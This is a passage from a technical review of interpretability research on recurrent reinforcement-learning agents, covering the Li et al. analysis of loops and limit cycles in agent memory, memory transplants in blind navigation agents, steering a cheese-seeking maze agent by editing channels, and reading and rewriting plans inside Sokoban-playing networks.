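Choosing a projection that favours rotation increases the risk of a misleading loop. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a method related to PCA and designed to bring out rotations, can show them where none exist.

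### Loops in mazes and arcade games

Researchers have reported loops in the memories of many kinds of game-playing agent. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two sets of tasks.

The first task was to find a goal in a 10 by 10 maze. A program blocks each cell with 30% probability and discards mazes that have no solution. The agent sees only the 3 by 3 cells around it, so it has to work out the layout as it goes. Its memory is a GRU. In the main experiments, the agent learned through evolution strategies, a method that tries many randomly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights towards the more successful ones.

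Li and colleagues trained the second set of agents on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun, using either PPO or evolution strategies. Each agent's memory was a plain recurrent network, a GRU or Mamba, which is a newer design whose update is linear in the old memory.

Each agent played several episodes in a row on the same level. When it reached the goal, the game returned it to the start without resetting its memory, so it could explore in the first few episodes and then use what it had found. A successful agent eventually took much the same route in every episode.

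Li and colleagues recorded the memory during this repetitive stage and plotted it with PCA. They show closed loops from eight Procgen games, with all three kinds of memory and both training methods. Because the memory was not reset between episodes, it must have returned to its starting point in some other way.

Li and colleagues explain the loop as a limit cycle of the agent and the game together, meaning a closed path that the system returns to if pushed slightly off it. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle, since it goes back to its usual swing after a nudge. A planet's orbit is a closed path but not a limit cycle, because a planet pushed into a slightly different orbit stays there. Li and colleagues suggest that limit cycles make agents robust by stopping small disturbances from building up in memory.

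### Why a forgetful network traces a loop

The mechanism they propose has two parts, a repeating input and a network that forgets. Once the agent repeats its route, it sees the same sequence of observations in every episode. Suppose that, for any observation u, the memory update f brings two different memories h and h′ closer together:

‖f(u,h) − f(u,h′)‖ ≤ λ‖h − h′‖, with λ < 1

After an episode of T steps, the difference has shrunk to at most λᵀ of its original size. With λ = 0.9 and T = 50, at most about 0.5% remains after one episode and 0.003% after two. The memory therefore approaches the same repeating path whatever it contained at the start. Li and colleagues prove this with a standard theorem about contraction maps.

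The proof is sound, and it makes the loops less surprising because it assumes nothing about rewards, goals or training. An untrained network that kept a fading average of its observations would also trace a loop if it received the same sequence of observations repeatedly. Li and colleagues recorded agents that had already settled into a routine, so they had selected for repeating observations. A loop in the plot therefore shows only that the agent repeats itself and that its memory does not drift, not that it uses the loop to choose its actions.

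Li and colleagues reply that a repeating input is not enough, because in a real game the memory also has to produce the actions that lead to those observations. To find loops that meet this condition, they used the following procedure:

1. They recorded the observations and actions from one round of the agent's routine.
2. They started the network from 100,000 random memories and fed each one the same observations over and over for 1,000 steps.
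3. They discarded any memory that had not settled into a repeating path.
4. They kept a path only if the network chose the recorded action at every step.

Most of the paths that closed failed the last step. Li and colleagues call these "ghost orbits" because they repeat perfectly under the replayed observations but would break down in a real game. They look like any other closed loop in a PCA plot, so a viewer cannot tell from the shape alone whether a loop belongs to working behaviour.

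The ghost orbits also complicate the account of forgetting. If the network forgot everything, all 100,000 memories would have ended on one path. They ended on many, so some difference between them survived 1,000 steps of identical input. A single unit shows how a network can forget small disturbances and still remember something. Suppose that the unit's value is updated by

hₜ₊₁ = tanh(2hₜ + uₜ)

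and that the input u stays close to zero. The unit settles near 0.96 or near −0.96, depending on where it started. Near either value, a small disturbance shrinks to about 17% at each step. But the sign never changes, so the unit can store one fact indefinitely, such as whether the goal is on the left. A small repeating input would make the value wobble around 0.96 or −0.96 in a regular pattern. The sign would then be the useful memory, and the wobble might be a by-product.

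The loops close in the full space, so they are not an artefact of projecting many dimensions onto two. In the paths that Li and colleagues kept, the memory ended within about 0.00001 of where it started. The gap is small partly because step 3 had already removed paths with a large one, but the result still shows that the network has paths that close.

They go further and treat smooth loops that do not cross themselves as a sign that the memory moves on a low-dimensional surface. The closed random walk is a counterexample, because it plots as a perfect circle even though it spreads over as many dimensions as it has steps. The memory in these agents does return to where it started, but the loop's smooth shape adds little evidence that the surface is low-dimensional.

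### Do disturbances die out?

To show that the loops attract nearby paths, Li and colleagues added random noise to the agent's memory at one step. In the mazes and most of the Procgen games they show, the path briefly left the loop and then rejoined it. Recovery was much slower in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent has to keep reacting to moving enemies or other fish. They suggest that these games repeat less exactly, which fits their mechanism. They present the results as plots and do not say how many runs recovered.

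These plots would leave out most of a disturbance. If the memory has 256 units and the noise is equally strong in all directions, a two-dimensional plot shows on average 2/256, or less than 1%, of the noise's squared size. A path could rejoin the loop on the plot while remaining far from it in the other 254 dimensions.

The stability index does not have this problem, because it uses distances in the full space. Li and colleagues ran two copies of the same agent and game, one with a tiny disturbance, and measured the distance δ between them at each step. The index is the average change in the logarithm of that distance:

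index = 1/(K − 1) Σₖ log(δₖ₊₁/δₖ)

They used K = 1,000 steps. A negative index means the copies come together, and a positive one means they move apart. An index of −0.01, for example, would reduce the distance between them to about 0.005% of its original size over those steps.

The trained agents' values were consistently below zero in all three cases: a GRU in the mazes, a GRU in the Procgen game Jumper, and Mamba in Jumper. Networks with random weights had positive values. Li and colleagues plot the distributions without giving averages, so the sign is the main result.

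This is good evidence that the trained agents recover from small disturbances. The comparison with random networks is less informative, because a random network's stability depends on the size of its weights. In a network with one unit and the update hₜ₊₁ = whₜ + uₜ, every disturbance is multiplied by w at each step. With w = 0.9 the index is −0.11, and with w = 1.1 it is +0.10, but neither network has learned anything. A fairer control would be a random network with weights small enough to make it stable. If that network traced similar loops when fed the same observations, the loops would not be a sign of learning.

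The negative index also suggests that the rhythm comes from outside the memory. A pendulum clock sets its own rhythm, so if someone pushes it forward along its swing, it stays slightly ahead. It never fully realigns with an identical clock that wasn't pushed, so the index for the pair would be close to zero. When the observations set the timing, as in Li and colleagues' proposed mechanism, a memory that has been pushed ahead returns to its original timing, which gives a negative index.

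The stability index is better evidence than Li and colleagues' further check, which uses the network's equations around 50 successive points on one maze agent's loop. They approximate the change in memory as F(h) = tanh(Wh + b) − h and report that the eigenvalues of its derivative all have negative real parts. They take this to mean that disturbances shrink at every point. That would follow if the memory changed continuously, but it changes in steps. If an update multiplied a disturbance by −2, the disturbance would double in size each time, yet the corresponding eigenvalue would still be negative, at −2 − 1 = −3. The formula also describes a plain recurrent network, whereas the agent had a GRU.

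### Injecting a converged memory

Li and colleagues also tested whether the agent uses what is in its memory, although only for the GRU in the mazes. An agent that starts with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to explore the maze and settle on a route. When they started an episode with the memory of an agent that had already settled on a route, the typical time fell to about 50 steps.

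They then scrambled parts of that memory before injecting it. They chose the parts using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which compares two sets of measurements on the same cases. Here the cases were thousands of settled routines, and the two sets of measurements described the behaviour and the memory in each.

For the behaviour, Li and colleagues drew the agent's route on a grid as a glowing line that fades with distance, so similar routes give similar images. For the memory, they used the average position of the loop. CCA looks for a direction u in the memory data and a direction v in the behaviour data whose scores have the highest possible correlation:

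ρ = uᵀΣ_XY v / √(uᵀΣ_XX u · vᵀΣ_YY v)

Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices of the memory and behaviour data, and Σ_XY measures how the two vary together. After finding the best pair of directions, the method repeatedly finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with all earlier pairs.

The results of the injections were:

| What the agent starts with | Typical time to settle |
|---|---|
| Empty memory | about 250 steps |
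| Converged memory | about 50 steps |
| Converged memory, only the top CCA directions kept | about 50 steps |
| Converged memory, only the top CCA directions scrambled | about 250 steps |

The paper's strongest result is that keeping the top directions preserved the whole benefit and scrambling them removed it, so those directions must carry information that helps the agent find its route. Li and colleagues do not report how many directions they kept, or what happens if an agent receives a converged memory from a different maze. If the memory stores a particular route, the agent should at first try to follow the wrong one. If it only stores something like "stop exploring", the agent should behave differently from both an agent with an empty memory and one with a memory from the same maze.

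### The directions that mattered and the loop on the plot

The appendices confirm that the scrambled directions came from CCA, not from the PCA plots that show the loops. CCA received only the average position of each loop, not its shape, its size or the order of the states around it. PCA subtracts the average before plotting, so a plot of one agent's loop leaves out the quantity that CCA used.

A memory with three units shows how the injection results could arise without the loop doing anything. Suppose that

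h = (10 cos θ, 10 sin θ, m)

where θ is how far the agent has got through the episode, and m is 1 if the goal is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Within any one maze, m is constant. A PCA plot shows a perfect circle that explains 100% of the variance, and m does not appear at all. The average position of the loop is (0, 0, m), so CCA can pick out only m. Scrambling m makes the agent search again. Scrambling the other two units does no lasting harm, because the observations soon bring them back to the circle. All four results in the table would come out the same.

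Real memories are unlikely to divide so cleanly, and the CCA directions may overlap with the plotted ones. Li and colleagues do not report the overlap, although the angles between the two sets of directions would be easy to calculate. Their experiment shows that the location of the loop in memory carries information the agent uses, but not that the agent uses its movement around the loop.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) tested the plotted components themselves, in a different kind of network. The researchers trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as the energy that holds them together, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. When they used PCA to plot how the network represented each number, the points formed a helix. They knew about phantom oscillations, so they checked whether the network depended on the plotted components. They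 kept only the first few, set the rest to zero and ran the remainder of the network, which recovered most of its accuracy. They also fitted a helix to the points and changed its dimensions. Stretching it shifted the predictions by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the arcs in the predicted energies.

A similar test could show whether an agent uses its position on the loop. Partway along the agent's route, an experimenter could replace its memory with the memory from ten steps later on the same loop. This leaves the loop's average unchanged, so it preserves any information about the maze stored in that average. If the agent chooses its moves by its position on the loop, it should make the move from ten steps later, even if that takes it into a wall. If it relies on the maze information and its current surroundings, it should carry on as before.

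### A match in three dimensions

Li and colleagues plotted thousands of routines by their first two or three CCA scores, once for memory and once for behaviour. The two plots looked very similar, with short routes near the middle and long routes near the edge. The researchers concluded that the memory preserves the relationships between behaviours.

CCA is designed to find directions that match, so some resemblance was likely. To see how much to expect, Li and colleagues built a control from random data. For every step of a real route, they generated a random memory state and adjusted it until the network's output layer chose the same action as the trained agent. These states produced the right actions but had no learned connection from one step to the next. (Li and colleagues call the control a random network, but no recurrent network produced its states in sequence.) They then compared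 10,000 of these artificial routines with the real behaviour.

The control also matched the behaviour well in the first three dimensions, but its correlations fell sharply after that. The trained agents' correlations stayed above 0.7 in all ten dimensions tested. High correlations in the first three dimensions are therefore the least informative, and these are the only dimensions that two- and three-dimensional plots show. The evidence for learning is in dimensions four to ten.

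There may be three dimensions because the maze agent has four moves. Every artificial state is shifted in the direction that produces its move, so averaging the states over a route cancels the noise and leaves the proportions of up, down, left and right moves. These four proportions add up to 1, so only three can vary independently. They also carry much information about where the route goes. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the three dimensions reflect position and action.

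They add that the control's plots looked disordered despite the high correlations. But they coloured the control's points with a random palette, whereas the colours in the main plots of trained agents vary smoothly with the length or direction of the route. Random colours would make any plot look less orderly. Using the same colour scheme for both would give a fairer comparison.

Li and colleagues also compared routes with memories in a way that does not depend on picking matching directions. They measured the distances between all pairs of routes and between the corresponding average memories. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.95 for Mamba in the mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper, so similar routes seem to have similar average memories. They don't report this correlation for the artificial routines, so it is unclear how much of the correlation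 comes from the actions alone.

### Beliefs or value gradients

Suppose that a loop is real and the agent uses it. The plot still does not show what the memory represents. The usual view is that a recurrent agent's memory tracks a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in, given what the agent has seen. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, published in May, propose that it tracks how the expected future cost would change if the state were slightly different. This quantity is the gradient of the value function:

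λ = ∇ₓV(x)

In control theory, the co-state measures how much a small change in the state would affect future cost. For a robot balancing a pole, the belief would include the pole's likely angle and speed, and the co-state would measure how much worse things would get if the pole leaned a little further. Leeftink and colleagues consider systems in which a change in the action has a proportional effect on how the state changes. In these systems, the best action depends only on the part of the co-state that corresponds to changes the action can make to the state, so an agent may not need to remember the full belief.

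The two accounts are "nested rather than opposed", as Leeftink and colleagues put it. A belief contains all the information the agent could use, and the co-state is the part it needs for its next action. In the simplest case, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the co-state is the best estimate of the state, x̂, multiplied by a fixed matrix P.

In that case, a PCA plot could not show whether the memory stores the position estimate x̂ or the gradient Px̂. Suppose that x̂ goes round a circle, x̂ = (cos t, sin t), and P multiplies the first coordinate by 4. A memory that stores x̂ gives a circle, and one that stores Px̂ gives an ellipse. But memory units have no natural scale, so a network that stores x̂ could also produce the ellipse.

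Finding loops in a particular type of network would also not help tell a mechanism from an artefact. Leeftink and colleagues show that networks whose update is linear in the old memory, such as Mamba, have the right form to carry a co-state exactly and that GRUs do not, but Li and colleagues found loops in both types.

Measuring the memory directly also gives only weak support for the new account in ordinary agents. Leeftink and colleagues used a simplified model of a nerve cell that fires repeatedly unless something stops it. The agent sees only a noisy voltage and has to bring the cell to rest. They calculated the true co-states on 500 optimal paths, then measured the share of the co-states' variation (R²) that a linear probe could predict from the memory of agents trained on the same task.

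The true state alone predicts the co-state with an R² of 0.870, so an agent that only tracked the state could score about that well. A GRU trained on reward scored 0.870, and an LSTM, another recurrent network, scored 0.727. Of the six types tested, only S6, at 0.909, was clearly above the state-only score. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training signal that pushed the memory towards the co-state, the GRU's score rose to 0.950. Agents trained this way also earned more reward in simulated humanoid walking. This shows that co-states are useful to remember, but without the added signal most of the agents had not learned to store more about them than the state already gives.

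To separate the two accounts, a researcher could add something to the environment that the agent has to remember to know the full state, but that never affects the cost. In a maze, this could be a lamp behind the agent that is either on or off. A probe could then test whether the agent's memory contains the lamp's state after the lamp goes out of view. It should if the memory tracks the full belief, but a memory that tracks only the value gradient need not contain it, because switching the lamp would not change the expected cost.

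## Navigation and Sokoban: memory transplanted and internal plans rewritten

A picture decoded from an agent's memory can support three claims of increasing strength: that the memory contains some information, that the agent uses this information to choose its actions, and that it uses the information in the form the picture shows. Suppose the picture is a floor plan of a corridor with a corner, decoded from the memory of an agent that has just walked through it. The agent may have stored a floor plan, or only a list of its moves, such as 8 steps forward, turn left, 12 steps forward. A decoder that has learned what houses look like could draw the same corridor from either memory, so even if the agent uses what it has stored, the picture does not establish that it uses a map.

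Accurate decoding supports only the first claim, as *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes for a recurrent network that solves puzzles. Testing the other two requires changing the agent's internal state, which researchers have done with agents that navigate houses, solve mazes and push boxes.

### Floor plans from a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to find its way through simulated copies of real houses without vision. The agent receives its position, its heading and the location of its goal, for example 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. It has no collision sensor, so it can infer that it has hit a wall only when a forward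 move takes it less far than usual. Its memory is an LSTM state of 3,072 numbers.

In 1,008 trips through houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time, but its path efficiency averaged only 62.9%. Wijmans and colleagues calculate path efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest possible path by the length of the agent's path, and they count a failed trip as zero. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46.0%, even with an oracle to choose the better direction at each wall.

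The agent needs its memory. When the researchers rebuilt the memory at each step from the latest observation alone, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance improved as they included more steps, up to about the last 1,000. The shortened memories were somewhat off-distribution, as Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge, but this is still good evidence that the agent uses information from long before, though it doesn't show what that information is.

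Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network, a decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering everything within 2.5 metres of where the agent had been. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for memories from an untrained network moved along the same paths. The drawings often included places the agent had not visited. If the agent had followed one wall, for example, the decoder would draw a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The researchers note that these predictions also rely on what the decoder has learned about the usual layout of houses.

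The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. Memories from an untrained network gave slightly better floor plans than memories from a trained one by the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but worse ones by a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked areas (53.1% against 61.8%). These agents navigate almost perfectly, so good navigation does not seem to require a map that this decoder can draw.

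Wijmans and colleagues also studied how the blind agent's memory registers collisions. A linear probe detected with 98% accuracy whether the agent had just hit something, and 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. A t-SNE plot of those ten showed four clusters: collisions, free forward moves, and two kinds of turn. The researchers had picked the ten numbers because they separated collisions from other moves, so a separate cluster of collisions was to be expected. They did not report setting these numbers to their collision values to see whether the agent would react as if it had hit a wall.

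### The memory transplant

For their main test of the map, Wijmans and colleagues let the agent walk from a start S to a target T and copied its final memory into a second blind agent of the same design. They then had the second agent walk from S to T. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent.

Not all of this gain comes from the memory. The researchers could test the second agent only on trips that the first had completed, whereas the 62.9% figure counts failures as zero. Without them, it would be about 66%. The better comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or with one from an untrained network. Agents with the transplanted memory beat both by 13 points in efficiency and 4 points in success. The memory was about equally useful for walking back from T to S.

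The second agent saved distance mainly by leaving out detours. Of 216 sampled trips by the first agent, 62% contained at least one loop that led nowhere, and these loops averaged 8.23 metres. On a measure of how much of this wandering it avoided, the second agent scored 0.52 with the transplanted memory and 0.21 with an empty one. It also took some shortcuts through places the first agent had not been. When the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the way back. Since 0.32 metres is only slightly more than one step forward, most of these shortcuts probably cut corners rather than leading through different rooms.

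The transplant shows that the memory contains useful information about the house, but not that the first agent uses the decoded map. Wijmans and colleagues trained the second agent to navigate with these memories, so it could have learned to extract information that the first agent never used. The first agent starts every trip with an empty memory, so its training would not teach it to reuse a full one. Li and colleagues' injection of converged memories is more direct evidence of use, because their network had no special training in reading them.

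The transplant also doesn't show that the information has the form of a map. If the memory held only the list of moves from the corridor example, an agent trained to read it could still find a shortcut. Eight steps forward are 2 metres and 12 are 3 metres, so walking straight to the end point covers 3.6 metres instead of 5, if nothing is in the way. The agent could also reverse the list to walk back. The first agent's memory keeps a poorer record of where it went during detours than of the rest of the trip, which fits a stored route at least as well as a complete map. A memory that has already dropped the detours would lead a second agent along a shorter path.

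Wijmans and colleagues use "map" broadly, for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts, and they make no claim about how the network stores it. In that sense, their conclusion is reasonable. To test the floor plan, someone could edit the first agent's memory mid-trip until the decoded floor plan shows a wall across an open doorway. If the agent steers by the map, it should look for another route.

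### A bright patch that follows the cheese

The group that trained the CoinRun agents to study misgeneralised goals also trained agents to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, this agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner or to the point where the routes separate.

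A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues plotted the channels as images and picked out by eye eleven with a patch of high activation at the cheese's position. When they moved the cheese, the patch moved with it, which shows that those channels contain information about the cheese's position.

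To test whether the agent uses the cheese's position, the researchers replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the agent's preferred move where the routes separate in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. So the agent does use the cheese's position, but the channels also affect its behaviour in other ways.

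A control with randomly chosen channels supports both conclusions. The table gives the average change in action probabilities over all open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the cheese channels. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing those channels had 70% of the effect it had with the cheese in a random place. Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

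### Moving the target with one number

Mini and colleagues also directly tested how the network represents this information. They chose a square in the maze, found the matching position in channel 55, and set the activation there to +5.5. This changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations, but the agent often went to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For a target t steps away, they multiplied the probabilities of the moves along the direct path and took the t-th root:

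P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

The score is the geometric mean of the move probabilities, so a longer path does not score lower just because it has more steps. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695.

The edits were less successful than these numbers suggest. If every move on a 20-step path has a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the path without deviating about once in 6,000 attempts, although it could still arrive after some wandering. A path can have the same score if 19 moves are certain and the agent almost never takes the one remaining turn. Comparing the score with the unedited agent's is therefore more informative than the score alone. The edits raised the score for targets at every distance from the agent's usual route to the top right corner.

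The edits worked less well when the target square was far from the agent's usual route or the maze was larger. The agent sometimes ignored the painted patch, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. Real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese outside the eleven channels.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the layer's activations with and without the cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from the activations while the agent navigated. This made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Subtracting the same difference also worked in another maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. These results are consistent with the difference marking the cheese's position. But adding the difference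 did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese, so it does not act like a dial for how strongly the agent seeks the cheese.

The interpretation of the bright patch was therefore partly right. A patch in a channel does act as a target at that place, and no comparable effect has been shown for the floor plans. But the agent does not always go to the target, and some of what guides it does not appear in the picture.

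### Plans drawn on the Sokoban board

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) agent, which has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. The agent's memory has three layers, each laid out like the 8 by 8 board with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates all three layers three times before each move.

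Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans would track two facts about each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later, and if so from which direction. The second is whether it will push a box off the square, and if so in which direction. For each fact, they trained a linear probe to predict up, down, left, right or never from only the square's 32 numbers. These probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly helped, so the information about a square appears to be stored at that square.

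Drawing the probes' predictions on the board as arrows produces what looks like a plan. The arrows mostly join into paths from boxes to targets. The plan often has flaws, such as a missing arrow, but these are usually corrected after a few moves. Over successive updates, paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. If a path turns out to be impossible, the arrows change to a longer route. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route after the game had begun, the arrows changed to a route around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a better route, the arrows switched to it in three examples out of five.

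Arrows that predict the agent's moves well may still not represent a plan. They could reflect habits that the agent has learned for common arrangements of boxes. Giving the agent extra computation before it moves helps to distinguish these possibilities. The researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave its network 15 more updates without changing the board. The arrows became steadily better at predicting what the agent would later do.

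They also built levels in which the obvious first move is a mistake. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it onto the target blocks the way to another box at the far end. If the network discovers this by searching back from the far end, longer corridors should need more thinking time. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no extra thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one at 6 squares, two at 10 and three at 14. In examples with the longest corridor, the arrows gradually extended from the far end to the entrance, and then the planned first push changed.

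In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that an agent of the same type sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which may give it extra time to compute. They also found that training rewards this behaviour.

### Writing a different plan

To find out whether the agent follows the arrows, Bush and colleagues wrote new ones into its memory. A linear probe has a list of 32 weights, w, for each possible answer. Adding these weights to a square's 32 numbers, g, makes the probe more likely to give that answer:

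g′ = g + w

They designed levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and others in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. By default, it took the shorter option. At every step, they wrote "never" on the squares of the short route. They also wrote an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent went the long way and solved the level. Random vectors of similar size served as a control. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, averaged over five sets of vectors.

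| Layer edited | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors did much better than the random ones, so the agent uses the information. But random vectors still sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels, with large differences between sets. Disturbing the memory along the whole short path is apparently sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it, and these levels have only one other route. When Bush and colleagues wrote only the arrows and left out "never", the success rate dropped, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route. The highest figures in the table may therefore mostly reflect the agent avoiding squares marked "never". The lower figures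 for boxes are better evidence that the agent follows a route written into its memory. A level with two long routes would be a stricter test, since the agent would have to take whichever one the researchers wrote.

The pictures after the edits provide further evidence. In the researchers' examples, the probe found the new arrows they had put on the edited squares, as expected, but the arrows on other squares also changed and completed the long route. The network had apparently treated the edit as the start of a plan and computed the rest.

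Bush and colleagues also used edits to help the agent. They took 200 levels with a blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. They wrote in an arrow directing the agent into the corridor, an arrow directing the box out of the way, or both, and the agent then solved levels it had failed before. This is harder to explain as a disturbance, because a disrupted agent is unlikely to solve a difficult puzzle by accident. The results also varied by layer. In the second layer, the agent's arrow worked well, but the box's arrow did no better than a random vector.

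### Reading the plan without a probe

Later work found much of the plan in single channels of the memory. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of a separately trained DRC agent and labelled 59 of them as path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves and others cover later moves, so the agent can store two different pushes from the same square for different times.

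To test the labels, the researchers stopped chosen channels from carrying information from one step to the next, while still letting them respond to the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the path group is larger, they also tried 37 path channels picked at random, and the drop was still 41.3%.

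They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, and compared this with editing through probes:

| What they edited | Edits that produced the intended action |
|---|---|
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a representation that predicts the agent's behaviour but does not cause it. They attribute this to probes also giving weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan. Suppose the network's behaviour depends on channel p, while channel q usually has the same value but affects nothing. A probe may give the two equal weight and predict perfectly. An edit of length 1 along the probe's direction then changes p by only 0.71, and the rest of the edit changes only q.

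The conclusion seems too strong for the box probe, which did nearly as well as the channels, with overlapping margins of error. The evidence is clearer for the agent-movement probe, although even the channels scored only 53.2% there. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute that score to including moments when the agent was pushing a box, when these channels have no effect. Edits to another set of channels, which encode only the next move, worked about 99% of the time. This is weak evidence about planning, because those channels come just before the choice of action.

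### A race between paths

Because the plan is in known channels, Taufeeque and colleagues could also look at the weights that connect them and work out how the network builds it:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent mark the first few squares of possible paths.
2. Other filters copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, forward from boxes and backward from targets. Weaker filters add turns.
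3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The team tested several of these steps by changing them. In one level, a path ran into a wall and the network switched to another route. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and extended it through the wall. When they repeated this on 512 levels, the neighbouring part of the path survived in 85.1% of cases for the channels that store later moves, but only 48.9% for those that store the next few. The team suggests that negative values have other uses in the short-term channels.

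The account also led to a correct prediction about larger puzzles. The agent had trained only on 10 by 10 boards (counting the outer walls), and it failed on a zigzag level once the board was larger than 15 by 15. In the path channels, the plan faded as it got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 sustained the plan, and the agent then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. On much larger boards the plan still faded, and multiplying the weights by more made the activations chaotic.

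Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that the network usually chooses the shorter of two paths only because it finishes that path first. Since the arrows usually follow the shortest route, a viewer might instead conclude that the network compares lengths. To test their explanation, the researchers took a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and drew both into the agent's starting memory with two squares missing from each. The network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The test used only one constructed level, but the result fits what the weights show.

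The interpretation of the Sokoban pictures as plans has therefore survived more tests than the interpretations of the floor plans or the cheese patches, but it is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the channels or explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. Moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason. The team found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different random starting points, but all four were DRC agents playing Sokoban. The grid-shaped memory of these agents makes it easy to store a plan square by square, and an agent with a different kind of memory may not do so.

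### What each kind of change can establish

These experiments differ in how much of the internal state the researchers replaced and in whether the original agent or a newly trained one used the resulting state.

| Change | What success can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the whole memory to a newly trained agent | Useful information is present | Whether the original agent uses it, and in what form |
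| Replace some channels with those from another situation | The agent uses something in those channels | Which of their contents matters |
| Write a chosen mark at a chosen place | The agent uses such marks roughly as the picture shows | Whether the same information is also stored elsewhere |
| Change the weights that build the picture | The picture develops in the way the researchers think | Whether other processes also contribute |

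Writing a mark is the most direct test of the form, but only if the control edits are good enough. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which edits networks that predict how an environment will develop, requires an edit to produce the whole intended sequence of later states. It also compares the edit with random edits and with edits aimed at the wrong target. A wrong-target edit is the more demanding control because it differs from the real one only in content. Mini and colleagues came close to this control by placing the same patch at each square of a maze. The patch's position predicted where the agent went, which would not have happened if the patch had merely confused the agent.

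A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The cheese agent has at least eleven channels that carry much the same information, and the Sokoban agent has several for each direction. If a researcher edits one channel and the agent's behaviour doesn't change, the agent may not use that information, or the unedited channels may have outweighed the edit.

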